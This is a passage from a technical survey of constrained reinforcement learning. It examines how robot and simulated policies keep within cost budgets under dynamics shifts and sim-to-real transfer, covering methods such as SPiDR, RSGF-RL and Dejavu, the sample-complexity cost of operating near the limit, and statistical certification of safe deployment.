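where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their positions, $r_{ij}$ is a safety radius, $d_0$ is a fixed margin, $v$ is the speed at which they approach each other and $a$ is their braking capacity. The last term is the braking distance, so doubling the approach speed makes it four times as long. The robot recalculates this margin for its current neighbours, however many robots were present in training.

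The method's safety appears to come mainly from the controller. In one task, robots that simply headed for their goals stayed safe 32% of the time. Adding the controller raised this to 98%, but only 49% of the robots reached their goals safely. With the learned policy as well, 99.8% stayed safe and 87% reached their goals safely.

Guo and colleagues prove that the controller prevents collisions, but only if time is continuous and each robot accounts for every relevant neighbour. The simulated robots act in discrete steps and track only their three nearest neighbours, which helps explain a violation rate of up to 2%. The controller also relies on a model of how the robots move and brake. The tests changed the number of neighbours but not these physical properties, so they don't show how well the method would work with changes such as weaker brakes.

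### Varying the size of the change

Testing a policy at several sizes of change can separate its slack from its sensitivity. The cost with no change shows how much slack the policy has, and the rate at which the cost rises as the change grows shows how sensitive it is. For example, testing the ordinary optimal courier only at a collision probability of 0.30 would show that it was over budget, but not that it had no slack before the change.

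Few of these experiments report results in this form. Ma and colleagues, for instance, used only one slip probability, 0.2, in their grid world. *Robust Gymnasium* notes that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect how algorithms compare.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng varied the share of recommendations that patients follow. When this share fell from 100% to 75% and then 50%, PPO-Lagrangian's Time-in-Range without a shield fell from 78.8% to 76.5% and then 75.8%. Ignoring half the recommendations lowered Time-in-Range much less than switching to a new patient did.

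The shield added 5.6, 5.3 and 5.0 points at the three compliance levels. The gain at full compliance is smaller than PPO-Lagrangian's average gain of 8.9 points in the main results, and it is unclear why. The figures should, if anything, favour the shield, because they use whichever penalty strength gave the best Time-in-Range.

Bossens and Nitanda tested their algorithms at several levels of distortion on Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The cost at each step was the cart's speed minus 0.15, and the discounted total had to be zero or less. Slow steps could therefore offset fast ones, just as very safe answers offset harmful ones in Safe RLHF. One of their robust methods had by far the lowest cost at every level of distortion, but this ranking alone doesn't show whether the method was less sensitive to distortion or simply started further below the limit.

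Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) avoid this offsetting in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by constraining the highest cost in a run instead of the total. They report that their method could satisfy the constraint even when the dynamics changed, in tests that included a version of Cartpole. They also prove that strong duality can fail for this kind of constraint even without uncertainty about the environment, so primal-dual training may miss the optimum.

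Training on a range of conditions does not remove the problem. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on simulated robots trained with gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia settings drawn from 0.3 to 1.7. The robots were then tested with settings of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. CPO and Sauté RL kept safety violations low but lost reward, and the other standard methods gave erratic results, even though all these methods received the true physical settings as input.

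Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues had better results with a shield that infers the physical settings from recent movements, combined with extra training to avoid actions that incur cost. The number of obstacles and the physics changed together, so the test can't show which caused the other methods' problems. The cost limit was also zero, so no policy could have had a margin below it.

Their theorem bounds the share of steps with a violation by $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the forecast's failure rate and $\bar\epsilon$ is some number between 0 and 1. If no safe action is ever available, $\bar\epsilon$ can be 1, and the bound then allows a violation at every step. The theorem is therefore informative only if the shield can nearly always find a safe action.

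Few safety violations after a change can also mean that the policy has stopped doing its task. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested driving policies on new maps. On a racing task, PPO-Lagrangian had a catastrophe rate of 2%, compared with 8% for a version that uses a vision-language model to anticipate danger. But the PPO-Lagrangian car barely moved, and its average reward fell from about 40 in training to about 0.1. On a task with merging traffic, the version with the vision-language model reduced the catastrophe rate from 41% to 26%.

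## Trials on physical robots after training in simulation

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose how the test environment would differ from the training one, but the differences between a physical robot and its simulator are unplanned. As and colleagues trained constrained policies only in simulation, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. They compared their own method, SPiDR, with domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a policy for a real machine.

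### How an average over simulators can understate the cost

With a cost budget, domain randomisation over simulators with random physical parameters $\xi$ means solving

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_r^\xi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_c^\xi(\pi)\big] \le d.$$

This constraint limits only the average cost across the simulators, so a policy can exceed the limit in some of them, and the real robot may resemble one of those. The simulators may also share an error, which would make the average wrong.

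In the earlier two-action example from As and colleagues, the simulators are identical, so they all share the same error. Changing how often each one appears in training makes no difference, and training always selects the action that exceeds the budget in reality. The same construction works for any nonzero error up to 0.25, so making the simulators more accurate does not remove the problem unless they become exact.

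A wider range of simulators may not help either. In a simulated version of the race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still exceeded the budget in the test environment.

### A penalty for disagreement between simulators

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation but changes the cost. At each step of training, it does the following:

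1. The policy chooses an action, and one simulator produces the next state, from which the run continues.
2. Several other simulators, $n$ in total, each predict the next state from the same starting state and action.
3. The program calculates the variance of these predictions for each number in the state, such as a position or a speed, and adds the variances up.
4. It adds a multiple $w$ of this sum to the cost.

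The penalised cost is therefore

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + w \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for the $j$-th number in the state. Any algorithm for constrained problems can then train on this cost with the original budget.

For example, suppose two simulators predict speeds of 0.9 and 1.1 m/s and their other predictions are identical. The variance is 0.01, so a weight of 45 adds a penalty of 0.45 to the cost. If they predict 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, the penalty is four times as large.

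The penalty works like a safety margin whose size depends on the policy. If the total penalised cost is within the budget, the policy's cost in the simulators is below the budget by at least the total penalty. A policy that relies on unpredictable manoeuvres needs a much larger margin than one that stays in states where the simulators agree.

A theorem by As and colleagues guarantees that a policy solving the penalised problem stays within budget on the real system, provided the penalty covers the gap between the simulators and reality. The theorem's penalty uses the true Wasserstein distance between them, which a designer can't measure. The penalty is also $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as the proof requires. In the two-action example, it would add 99 to the cost of each action, so no policy would be feasible. A penalty of 0.99 would be enough, and would leave the second action as the only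 choice.

Another theorem justifies using the variance instead. With high probability, the Wasserstein distance is at most a multiple of the variance, plus terms for the remaining mismatch and for sampling error. The theorem mainly assumes that the real dynamics are close, in KL divergence, to the average of the simulators. Like the KL uncertainty sets described earlier, this assumption rules out transitions that are impossible in every simulator, but the simulators can agree perfectly about a state and all be wrong.

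The sampling-error term also makes this theorem uninformative for robots. If the system's states outnumber the simulators making predictions, that term alone exceeds the largest possible distance between two states. A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the evidence for SPiDR comes from experiments.

### The race car and the quadruped

The race car had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Hitting an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions had higher costs. Each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. The quadruped, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk forwards, backwards or sideways and to turn. A step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint passed 75% of its limit in either direction, because excessive joint movement can make the legs hit each other.

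As and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds. They tested each policy five times on the car or ten times on the quadruped, and gave every quadruped policy the same sequences of commands.

SPiDR and domain randomisation both met the budget in simulation, but only SPiDR met it on the real machines. Domain randomisation's cost was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times on the quadruped. These ratios partly reflect how far below the budget SPiDR stayed. On the quadruped, a violation means that a joint entered a range the designers wanted to avoid, not that the robot fell.

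A lack of slack would explain why even a small rise in cost could exceed the budget, but not why the actual rise was so large. The size of the rise depends on how the policies behaved and on the errors in the simulators.

On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward. The policies trained with domain randomisation often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's drove more slowly and did not. The car earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for each step near it, so overshooting reduces both. This result is compatible with the proof that the best permitted policy uses its whole budget, because the proof applies to policies compared in a single environment, and a policy that is optimal in simulation can be both less safe and less successful on the real machine.

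On the quadruped, SPiDR and domain randomisation lost similar amounts of reward when they moved from simulation to the robot. As and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO instead of soft actor-critic, the algorithm they used elsewhere. SPiDR again met the budget on the robot, but domain randomisation met it only in simulation.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU, a robust method by Queeney and Benosman that trains in a single simulator and uses pessimistic estimates of future reward and cost. On the quadruped, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomisation. As and colleagues think the lack of varied simulators was the main reason it failed, so the comparison does not show that pessimistic estimates are a bad idea. They suggest that combining RAMU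 with domain randomisation might work better.

### Why a lower budget was not enough

A simpler way to create a margin is to train with a lower budget. On the car, As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The lower budgets reduced the cost on the real car, but it stayed above the original budget. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint, so that result is weak evidence of how well a margin of this size would work.

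A more basic limit on lowering the budget is that it can't go below zero. If a slow car and a fast car both avoid every obstacle in the simulator, both have a cost of zero, so any budget that allows one also allows the other. SPiDR's penalty can distinguish them if the simulators' predictions of where the car will end up differ more for the fast car. But the penalty doesn't depend on what is nearby, so the same difference in predictions adds the same amount in an open space as next to an obstacle.

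As and colleagues describe SPiDR as "zero-shot", meaning its policies need no training on the real system, but they use the real system to choose the weight $w$. They start with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, test the policy on the machine, and lower the weight until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first policy is already safe if the starting weight is high enough, so the later tests only improve performance.

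This argument depends on the designer knowing how high the first weight must be. The procedure also removes slack on the real robot, just as ordinary training does in the simulator. A policy tuned until its measured cost is close to the budget could exceed the budget when the battery runs down, the floor gets slippery or a joint wears out.

### Six transfers between simulators

As and colleagues also ran six tests in which one simulator stood in for the real world. Five of them varied physical parameters that had stayed fixed in training. In the sixth, the race car trained on a simplified model of its motion and was tested on a more realistic one.

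| Task | What incurs a cost | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart swinging up a pole | Cart position outside its limits | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Joint speed outside its limits | Torso length |
| Running quadruped | Joint position outside its limits | Torso density, friction and the strength of one type of motor |
| Walking humanoid | Joint position outside its limits | Friction and knee-motor strength |
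| Point robot moving to a goal | Hitting vases or entering hazard zones | Damping and mass |
| Race car | Collisions and leaving the arena | Tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics |

SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, while both domain randomisation and training on a single simulator exceeded it in every task. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks, but only SPiDR met the budget on the race car.

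The first five results are surprising because the training simulators did not vary the parameters that changed in the test. The simulators could differ only in other ways, such as the strength of other motors. A likely explanation is that a state sensitive to one physical parameter tends to be sensitive to others. In the cart task, the simulators' predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push can make it fall either way, and when the cart pushed hard. Avoiding such states and actions would protect against many different errors, but not against an error in a part of the task where the simulators' predictions agree.

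To check whether the penalty was large enough, As and colleagues compared it with the measured difference between training and test costs. The penalty exceeded the difference in every task, although only slightly for the humanoid. They also varied the number of simulators making predictions in three tasks. Eight or more were enough to meet the budget, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

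### A humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents RSGF-RL, a method that aims to keep the policy close to feasible during training as well as at the end. It can use a joint chance constraint with an allowed violation probability of $\delta$.

Let $\theta$ be the policy network's parameters, and let $G(\theta)$ be the probability of leaving the safe set minus $\delta$, so that a positive value means a violation. If $g_r$ is the direction in which ordinary training would move the parameters to raise reward, RSGF-RL finds the direction $x$ that solves

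$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - g_r\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha\, G(\theta) + \langle \nabla G(\theta), x\rangle + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|x\|^2 \le 0,$$

and then moves the parameters by $h x$, where $h$ is the step size and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If the ordinary update satisfies the inequality, RSGF-RL leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it takes the closest direction that does. When the policy is feasible, the inequality limits how much of its remaining slack one update can use, to a share of about $\alpha h$. When the policy violates the constraint, the update has to reduce the violation.

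This controls how quickly training approaches the limit but does not create a lasting margin. Mestres and colleagues prove that training comes close to points where no small permitted change raises reward. Such a point can lie exactly on the limit.

They also bound the violation during training. If the step size is constant and small enough, then with high probability, after $t$ updates,

$$G(\theta_t) \le (1-\alpha h)^t\, G(\theta_0) + \big(1-(1-\alpha h)^t\big)\,\bar{c}.$$

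The first term is what remains of any initial violation. The second allows for errors in estimating $G$ and its gradient, and $\bar{c}$ shrinks as training uses more data and less biased estimates. A designer could tighten the constraint by $\bar{c}$ to cover these errors.

However, the bound gives almost no protection with the humanoid's settings. Because $\alpha h$ is 0.00001 and training on the squatting task takes about 6,000 updates, 94% of an initial violation could remain at the end. An error of 0.01 in the gradient makes $\bar{c}$ at least 2.5, which is more than the largest possible violation, since a probability can't exceed its limit by more than 1.

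For the experiments, Mestres and colleagues replaced the probability constraint, which tended to stall learning, with a limit on expected total cost. Each unsafe step adds almost 1 to this cost, and each safe step subtracts a tiny amount. Without discounting, this limit implies the original constraint. But the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so an unsafe step at the end of a 500-step episode counts for less than 1% of one at the start. For the humanoid, with $\delta = 0.1$, the paper's formula then gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of failure, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1.

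In simulation, the method worked much better than these bounds suggest. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 m above the ground when squatting. RSGF-RL violated the constraints less often than ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, it was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied greatly between tasks.

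Mestres and colleagues then ran their policies on the real humanoid and on a Crazyflie, a small drone, without further training. The drone had to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. They report that it avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The results show that the policies can work on real robots, but it is unclear how reliably, because they don't report the number of hardware trials or a violation rate for either robot.

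They acknowledge that these experiments did not meet the theorems' conditions on the amount of data and the step size, and that the biases in the estimates are not known precisely. In the crawling task, the height limit also changed during training, which the theory does not directly cover.

Even if all its conditions held, the bound would cover only violations in the environment that supplied the training data, which was a simulator. For the transfer to real robots, Mestres and colleagues relied on domain randomisation, which failed to meet the budget in both of As and colleagues' robot tasks. The required clearance of 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge may have contributed to the drone's success, since a small error in flight could reduce this distance without causing a collision.

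### What a few trials can show

Five or ten trials are enough to detect a large difference, such as a cost 26 times as high. They are also more informative about a cost that builds up over many steps, like the quadruped's joint violations, than about a failure that happens at most once per run. If a policy completes ten independent trials without such a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After five such trials, the upper limit is 45%. A policy that fails in 10% of runs would complete ten trials without a failure 35% of the time, and five trials 59% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure.

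Pooling the quadruped's 50 trials, ten for each of five policies, lowers the upper limit to about 6%. This limit applies to the average of the five policies, so one of them could be worse. More trials of the same kind also can't reveal failures that occur only in other conditions. Every run of the race car, for instance, began from roughly the same position.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to reach goals among obstacles, with a CVaR constraint on its cost. The policy succeeded in 98.3% of simulated runs, and they report that it also transferred successfully to a real Clearpath Jackal robot.

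To cover sensor errors that trials might miss, He and colleagues also checked their policies mathematically. For each of a set of states, they calculated every action the policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, and tested whether all of them stayed within safety margins. Their policy passed in 99.1% of states, but a run through hundreds of states can easily include one where it fails. The check still detected a weakness in RCPO, one of the methods they compared, that average cost did not show. RCPO had a lower average cost in simulation than their policy (1.17 against 1.52), but it passed in fewer states and collided in more runs (4.0% against 1.7%).

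None of these studies measured how often a constrained policy exceeded its budget over weeks or months of routine operation. Their trials therefore don't show how wear, repairs, new surroundings or changes in use affect a policy that was within budget when first tested.

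## What limited data can establish about a policy near its limit

Trials on the real system measure a policy's cost directly, but random variation can hide a small gap between that cost and the budget. The courier's budget of 0.05 allows an average of 50 collisions per 1,000 deliveries. The optimal courier averages exactly 50, but it causes more than that in nearly half of all batches of 1,000 deliveries. A courier that is 20% over budget causes 50 or fewer in about one batch in ten.

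If the cost of an episode has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $n$ episodes typically differs from the expected cost by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. We can show that a policy is within budget only if this error is smaller than the slack $s$, so $n$ must be at least on the order of $\sigma^2/s^2$, which means that a policy with half the slack needs four times as many episodes.

### Crossing the limit while learning

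An algorithm that learns in the environment where its policy will run faces this error at every update. If it aims at the limit, and its cost estimates are too low about as often as they are too high, about half of its policies will exceed the limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five earlier algorithms whose guarantees let the total violation over $K$ episodes grow in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. The average violation per episode then shrinks, but the total can keep growing, for example from 100 after 10,000 episodes to 1,000 after a million.

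They prove that a learner can avoid violations altogether, with high probability, if the designer already knows a policy with some slack. Their algorithm OptPess-LP works as follows:

1. Run the known policy and estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from the results.
2. Add an allowance for error to each estimated cost. The allowance for an action shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the program has tried it.
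3. Keep running the known policy until its own cost, allowance included, is less than halfway from its true cost to the limit.
4. From then on, consider only policies whose cost is within the limit even with the allowance. Run the one with the highest reward, estimated optimistically so that the program tries new actions.

For example, suppose the courier knows that the long route is free of collisions but knows nothing about the short one. A short trip can cause at most one collision, so the courier can safely take the short route on 5% of its deliveries. Once the data show that the risk is at most 0.40, it can raise this share to 12.5%. As the upper estimate of the risk falls toward 0.20, the share rises toward the optimal 25%, and the courier's collision rate approaches the limit from below.

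If the designer knows only that a policy with slack exists, Liu, Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm can still keep the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. It trains against a budget lower than the true one, and the gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ episodes. The constant can be very large because the lowered budget may be impossible to meet at first. This phase can last on the order of $H^4|S|^3|A|/s_0^2$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $s_0$ is the slack of the safe policy. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and a slack of 1, that is 20 million episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. The total also lets slack in safe episodes offset excess in unsafe ones, so it can hide some violations.

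### The price of never exceeding the limit

Other researchers have worked out how much data it takes to find a single good policy. Their results depend on the Slater constant $\zeta$, the largest slack of any policy. For the courier, $\zeta$ is 0.05, the slack of always taking the long route, even though the optimal policy has no slack.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs is on the order of

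$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ if it may exceed the limit by } \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{|S||A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\text{ if it may not exceed it at all.}$$

The first figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The second is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$, which is 400 when the horizon $H$ is 20 steps and the Slater constant $\zeta$ is 1.

This factor comes from the margin the learner has to leave below the limit. A margin of $m$ reduces reward by about $m$ times the Lagrange multiplier. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at most $H/\zeta$, because giving up all of the reward would create at least $\zeta$ of slack. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs a margin as small as $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ in the worst case. It then has to estimate cost to within that margin instead of within $\varepsilon$, which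 takes $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as much data.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor $1/\zeta^2$ in problems with long-run average rewards when the policy must meet the constraint exactly. The factor disappears when small violations are acceptable. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that $\zeta$ is hard to estimate in practice. Any positive lower bound on $\zeta$ can be used instead, but a smaller bound requires more data.

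### Slow progress near the limit

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, study an algorithm called LB-SGD, which makes slack part of the objective. With one constraint, it maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero. The price of cost is now $\eta$ divided by the slack, so it rises before the policy reaches the limit. In PPO-Lagrangian, it rises only after the policy has crossed it.

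For the courier, this objective is highest at a slack of $\eta/20$, where 20 is the Lagrange multiplier. With $\eta = 0.2$, the courier takes the short route 20% of the time and earns 6.8. A smaller $\eta$ brings the policy closer to both the optimum and the limit.

Getting closer to the limit takes much more data, because the algorithm divides by the slack $s$, which it has to estimate from samples. An error of $e$ in the slack changes $1/s$ by about $e/s^2$, so an equally accurate update requires $e$ to shrink in proportion to $s^2$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the number needed grows as $1/s^4$, and halving the slack requires 16 times as many samples.

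LB-SGD needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples in total to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, apart from errors due to the limits of the policy network. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for an algorithm that satisfies the constraint only on average during training. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a million times as much data with LB-SGD, compared with 10,000 times as much with the other algorithm. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the larger data requirement is a property of safe exploration or only of their algorithm and proof.

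The guarantee also requires a safe starting policy and, near the limit, a direction of change that reliably increases the slack. Under the guarantee, every policy during training stays at least $c\eta$ inside the limit with high probability, but $c$ can be tiny. With one constraint, a discount factor of 0.99 and the other constants in the formula set to 1, $c$ is about 0.00001.

### Testing a candidate on another policy's records

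All these algorithms learn about new policies by running them in the real environment. The alternative is to judge a new policy from records of an old one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents such a method, HCPI. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error level $\delta$, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$. This bound applies to a single test. Thomas's 2017 erratum, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the error bound for $k$ repeated tests from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. At 5% per test, the bound reaches 100% after 20 tests, so it no longer guarantees anything.

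Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Dejavu, so that one guarantee holds over an unlimited series of tests. It starts with a safe policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ already in operation. The designer trains a candidate $\pi_{\text{new}}$ in a simulator, without records from the real system, and then freezes the candidate. The test has three steps.

**Reweight the recorded costs.** For each recorded episode, Dejavu calculates

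$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \,\min\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)},\; \rho_{\max}\Big)\, c_t.$$

The product, called the importance weight, is how many times as likely the candidate would have been as the old policy to take the recorded actions. If the old courier takes the short route 10% of the time and the candidate would take it 20% of the time, each collision on that route counts twice. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out, so the calculation needs no model of the environment. If no weight exceeds the cap $\rho_{\max}$, the average of $X$ is the candidate's expected cost over the first $H$ steps. Dejavu adds the largest possible cost of any later steps.

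**Compute an upper bound.** The bound works like a series of bets that the candidate's expected cost is below some value. Let $R$ be the largest possible $X$, and let $m$ be the value in question divided by $R$. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and after episode $n$ the capital is

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\Big(1 + b_n\Big(m - \frac{X_n}{R}\Big)\Big),$$

where the bettor fixes the stake $b_n$ before seeing $X_n$. If the true average is at or above the value, no choice of stakes makes the capital grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. With an error level of 5%, a twentyfold gain is therefore strong evidence that the expected cost is lower. The upper bound is the lowest value against which the capital has reached $1/\alpha$.

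**Deploy, wait or refuse.** Dejavu deploys the candidate once the upper bound is within the budget. Otherwise it keeps the old policy running and collects more episodes, up to a maximum. The designer can check the bound after every new batch, because it holds at all sample sizes at once. Checking an ordinary 95% confidence bound repeatedly would give a false pass more than 5% of the time.

Dejavu covers an unlimited series by splitting a total error $\alpha$ into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. All tests against the same old policy split one share and can reuse that policy's records. When a test passes, its error level carries over to the next test. This is sound because if the deployed candidate is safe, its test used none of the permitted error. Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most $\alpha$ plus the probability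 that the first policy was unsafe.

### How slack determines the amount of data

An inaccurate simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it can produce candidates that take a long time to pass. In Proposition 6.1, Tangri and Calliess prove that a candidate with slack $s$ needs an expected number of episodes of at least

$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\; \frac{\Gamma}{s}\Big\}.$$

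Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $X$, and $\Gamma$ is $R$ minus the budget if no cost can arise after step $H$. The factor $\kappa = (R+\Gamma)/(2\Gamma)$ is close to 1 when the budget is far below $R$. In such cases, the expected number with a suitable fixed stake is at most about twice as large.

In the courier example, suppose all the weights are 1, as when the firm tests a policy on its own records, and the error level is 5%. Then $R = 1$, $\Gamma = 0.95$ and $\kappa = 1.026$. At an expected cost of 0.04, the variance is $0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.0384$ and the slack is 0.01, so the bound is $5.99 \times 385/1.026$, or about 2,250 deliveries. The last column of the table gives the expected number of deliveries with the best fixed stake, calculated from a more exact lemma in the same paper.

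| Share of short routes | Reward | Expected cost | Slack | Lower bound on deliveries | Deliveries with the best fixed stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 0.05 | 114 | 116 |
| 12.5% | 6.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 230 | 380 |
| 16.7% | 6.67 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 680 | 910 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2,250 | 2,660 |
| 24.5% | 6.98 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 272,000 | 283,000 |

Moving from the fourth row to the fifth raises the reward by less than 3% but the data requirement about a hundredfold. In practice the test needs even more data, because the best stake depends on the cost being measured.

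Reweighting increases the number of deliveries needed. If the old courier takes the short route 10% of the time, a candidate that takes it 20% of the time needs about 5,450 deliveries instead of 2,660, because the evidence comes from half as many short trips, each given double weight. If the old courier never takes the short route, its deliveries provide no evidence about that route. Over many steps the weights multiply, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) notes that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the run. Dejavu limits this growth by penalising candidates during training for differing from the old policy.

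A candidate with no slack is within budget, but the test will probably never pass it. The bets are exactly fair, so the capital reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, however many episodes the firm records. A better test wouldn't fix this, because records from a policy at the limit look almost the same as those from a policy slightly above it. A test that reliably passed the first would often pass the second.

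The constrained optimum is therefore the hardest safe policy to certify. A designer can create slack by training to a lower budget in the simulator, and Proposition 6.3 of Tangri and Calliess, given earlier, bounds that slack. Without this margin, a candidate policy that uses its whole budget in simulation will exceed it in reality if the simulator underestimates its cost, and the test should reject it.

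*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of test, which uses a random sample of labelled runs to certify that at most 25% of the recorded runs in a training set are unsafe. When the unsafe share was 21 percentage points below the limit, 64 labels were enough to obtain a certificate half the time. At 3.7 points below the limit it took 1,064 labels, and at 1.4 points even 3,200 were too few. Sets at or above the limit almost never passed.

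### Three simulated deployments

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with CPO, SPiDR and HCPI on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. They used a second simulator as the real environment and deliberately set up the training simulator to make each task look safer than it was.

| Task | What incurs a cost | How the "real" environment differed | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot | Each step above 3.21 m/s | Motors 10–30% stronger, less damping, up to 10% less mass | 5 |
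| PointGoal, a robot moving to a goal | Each step in a hazard or by a wall | Similar changes, plus a one-step delay in the motors | 8 |
| IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid | Each visit to an icy tile | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 1.4 |

Dejavu was allowed a 10% probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy, and it stayed within that limit in all three tasks. It also earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. With 20 seeds, though, the experiment is only a rough check on the limit. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would still fail in two or fewer of 20 runs about one time in five.

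CPO learned directly in the "real" environment and earned the highest reward, but it often deployed policies over the limit, as its theory allows.

SPiDR stayed safe in all three tasks but earned less reward than Dejavu, and the experimental setup favored it. Tangri and Calliess chose SPiDR's penalty weight separately for each task by trying four or five values on three versions of the "real" environment. SPiDR's data count of zero excludes these trials. On the two robot tasks, SPiDR also trained on motor strengths from 1.0 to 1.4, a range that includes the true values, while Dejavu's simulator used only 1.0.

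HCPI was safe but barely improved on its starting policy. The comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to its test, because the two methods also found their candidates differently. HCPI took a single CPO step based on 64 recorded episodes, while Dejavu trained each candidate for 4.1 million simulated steps. On the robot tasks, HCPI ran about 30 tests per seed, each with an error level of 7.5%, so by the erratum's formula it had no guarantee for the whole series.

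Dejavu needs a lot of slack too. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the largest possible $X$ is about 272, and each test may collect at most 1,024 new episodes. By Proposition 6.1, the expected data requirement of a candidate in the first test exceeds this limit unless its slack is at least about 2.1, out of a budget of 5. The simulated budget equaled the real one in all three tasks, so the training constraint did not create this slack. It probably came from starting with a very safe policy and changing it in small steps.

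### What a pass does and does not cover

At an error level of 5%, an unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of passing, but more than 5% of the policies that pass may be unsafe. If 100 firms each test a candidate that is slightly over budget, up to five may pass on average, and all of those will be unsafe. On a task called PointGoal2, Haroon and Fleming's procedure issued a certificate in about 5% of repetitions. Every certificate was wrong, even though the error rate was within the permitted 10%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the designer has independent reasons to expect slack.

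Dejavu's guarantee also assumes that no importance weight exceeds the cap. When the cap takes effect, it lowers the estimated cost, which can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the old courier takes the short route 5% of the time, the candidate would take it 30% of the time, and the cap is 2.7, as in the experiments. The true weight of a short trip is 6, but the test uses 2.7. It therefore estimates the candidate's cost at 0.027 instead of 0.06, and with enough records it will almost certainly pass an unsafe courier.

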